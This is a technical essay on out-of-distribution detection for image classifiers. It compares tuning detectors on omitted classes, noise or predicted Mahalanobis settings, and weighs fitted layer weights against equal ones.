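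The averages hide a difference between kinds of outlier. For PLF on the ImageNet ResNet-50, replacing noise with omitted classes raised AUROC on the two sets of similar classes, from 64.5% to 73.8% on SSB-Hard and from 78.0% to 82.3% on NINCO. On Textures, AUROC *fell* from 95.4% to 90.3%. VRA had the same pattern. This is what one would expect if noise teaches a detector to notice odd surface patterns and omitted classes teach it to notice unfamiliar objects. (The paper's text says that omitted classes were best for PLF on all five ImageNet outlier sets, but its table shows this for only three.)

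Mondal and colleagues also compared their results with OpenOOD's, which come from tuning on real outliers. On the two versions of ImageNet, tuning on omitted classes worked as well on average for outliers close to the training data. For more distant outliers, it did worse with all five detectors on both versions, by 1.7 points on average. Across all four training sets, VRA and PLF, which have more settings than the other three detectors, averaged 1.2 points lower than with real outliers, while the other three averaged almost the same.

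### Would it work for layer weights?

None of these five detectors weights layers, so any conclusion about layer weights is an inference. Each detector works at a particular layer, and its settings control how it processes that layer's activations. A ResNet ensemble with one weight for each of its four or five blocks would have more settings than VRA's three and fewer than PLF's seven, so by that comparison it might benefit. But changing a layer weight changes how much the detector relies on that layer, which the study didn't test.

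An experiment could test this by computing Mahalanobis scores at every block of the retrained networks, with the pixel change switched off. The scores will have different scales in different networks, so the researcher should standardise each network's scores separately, using unseen images of the remaining classes. A logistic regression on the pooled scores would then give one set of weights for the original network.

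A fair test would compare the weights from omitted classes with an equally weighted sum of the same standardised scores, and with weights fitted to noise, to FGSM images and to real outliers from another dataset. It should report results for new classes, distant outliers and covariate shifts separately. If the weights from omitted classes don't beat equal weights even on new classes, there is little reason to retrain.

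As an easier check, the researcher can fit the weights on all but one of the retrained networks and test them on the remaining one, using the classes omitted from its training as outliers. If the weights fail there, they probably won't work on the original network either.

### Why omitted classes may suit semantic shift better than covariate shift

Images from an omitted class usually share the same cameras, resolution and processing as the rest of the dataset. They should therefore differ little from it in the early layers and mostly in the later ones. A detector with weights fitted to these images may then miss blur, sensor noise or a change of scanner.

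*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its test of brain–computer interfaces, which translate recordings of imagined movements into commands. The researchers left one movement out of training to imitate a user who does something unfamiliar, and they note that their test covers only this kind of error.

To see what could go wrong, suppose a network has an early and a late layer whose standardised scores are independent. New classes raise the early score by 0.2 and the late score by 2, while a covariate shift raises only the early score, by 3.

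| Layer weights | AUROC on new classes | AUROC on covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to omitted classes | 92% | 58% |
| Equal | 86% | 93% |

If the omitted classes are perfect substitutes for new classes, the fitted weights gain 6 points on new classes and lose 35 on the covariate shift. Their average is better only if new classes make up more than about 86% of future outliers.

Correlation can make this worse. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the fitted weight for the early layer becomes negative, and AUROC on the covariate shift falls to 15%, compared with 89% for equal weights. Forbidding negative weights prevents this reversal, but the detector would still ignore the early layer.

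Another option is to mix several kinds of substitute outliers. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) uses a mixture of noise, blends of two training images, and images with shuffled patches to tune ODIN and the size of the pixel change in a Mahalanobis detector. A designer could add blurred images and images from omitted classes to such a mixture before fitting layer weights. The proportions would matter because they amount to a guess about which outliers will arrive.

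### Predicting a setting from the training data

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, try to predict a good setting instead of tuning it on substitutes. Their detector rescales each feature vector $z$ before computing the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

With $\beta=0$ the vector doesn't change, and with $\beta=1$ every vector has length one, as in *Mahalanobis++*. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them, and negative values increase them. Janiak and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ varied widely between models and outlier datasets.

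They then trained a regression to predict it from the geometry of the in-distribution features, such as how variance is spread across directions and how many dimensions the data seem to have. The table gives the average share of outliers missed (FPR95) for 15 vision models. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set.

| Choice of $\beta$ | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
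|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 41.5% | 37.5% |
| Always 1 | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| Predicted | 37.5% | 36.1% |
| Best value, chosen using the outliers | 35.8% | 35.3% |

For the ordinary Mahalanobis score, using the predicted $\beta$ closes half of the gap between always using 1 and using the best value. But the regression predicts $\beta$ inaccurately, with an average error of 0.72, and explains only a quarter of the variation in the best value. The comparisons also include only two fixed values, so a constant such as 0.5, or the average of the best values on other datasets, might do just as well.

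The method still depends on outliers, because training the regression requires the best $\beta$ for other outlier datasets. Janiak and colleagues describe the method as using only in-distribution data, but this is true only of the regression's inputs. They always leave the test dataset out of training, so the test is fair, but the predictions could still fail on outliers unlike any in their collection of datasets.

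The same approach could in principle predict layer weights from measurements at each layer. This looks plausible because they found a correlation of 0.85 across models between detection performance and a measure that combines the local number of dimensions with how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. But a measure that identifies good models may not identify good layers within one model. Unlike omitting classes, this approach wouldn't imitate any particular shift, although the layers it favoured would depend on the outliers used to fit the regression.

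### Is retraining worth the cost?

An equally weighted sum of standardised scores needs one trained network and a calibration set. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) avoids tuning on outliers even more simply, by adding up the Mahalanobis scores of all layers with equal weights. It also tests the penultimate layer alone.

Mondal and colleagues used 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each architecture on the full ImageNet. They report that each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation, which is too short to include training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. They also warn that their procedure could require a lot of computation for large language models and for networks that label every pixel.

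A designer could train far fewer extra networks by fixing $M$ in advance, since its value made little difference in most of the reported tests. On CIFAR-10 this would cut the number from 50 to 10. The same networks can also tune any number of detectors, so retraining is easier to justify when comparing several.

The case for retraining is weaker when only the layer weights need to be set. To be justified, retraining would have to beat equal weights on the outliers the designer expects, and the published results don't include that comparison. Retraining looks most worthwhile when the network is small and the main concern is new classes recorded with the same equipment, such as an unfamiliar product on a factory line with a fixed camera. If the camera or lighting may change too, equal weights are the safer choice until someone compares the two methods.
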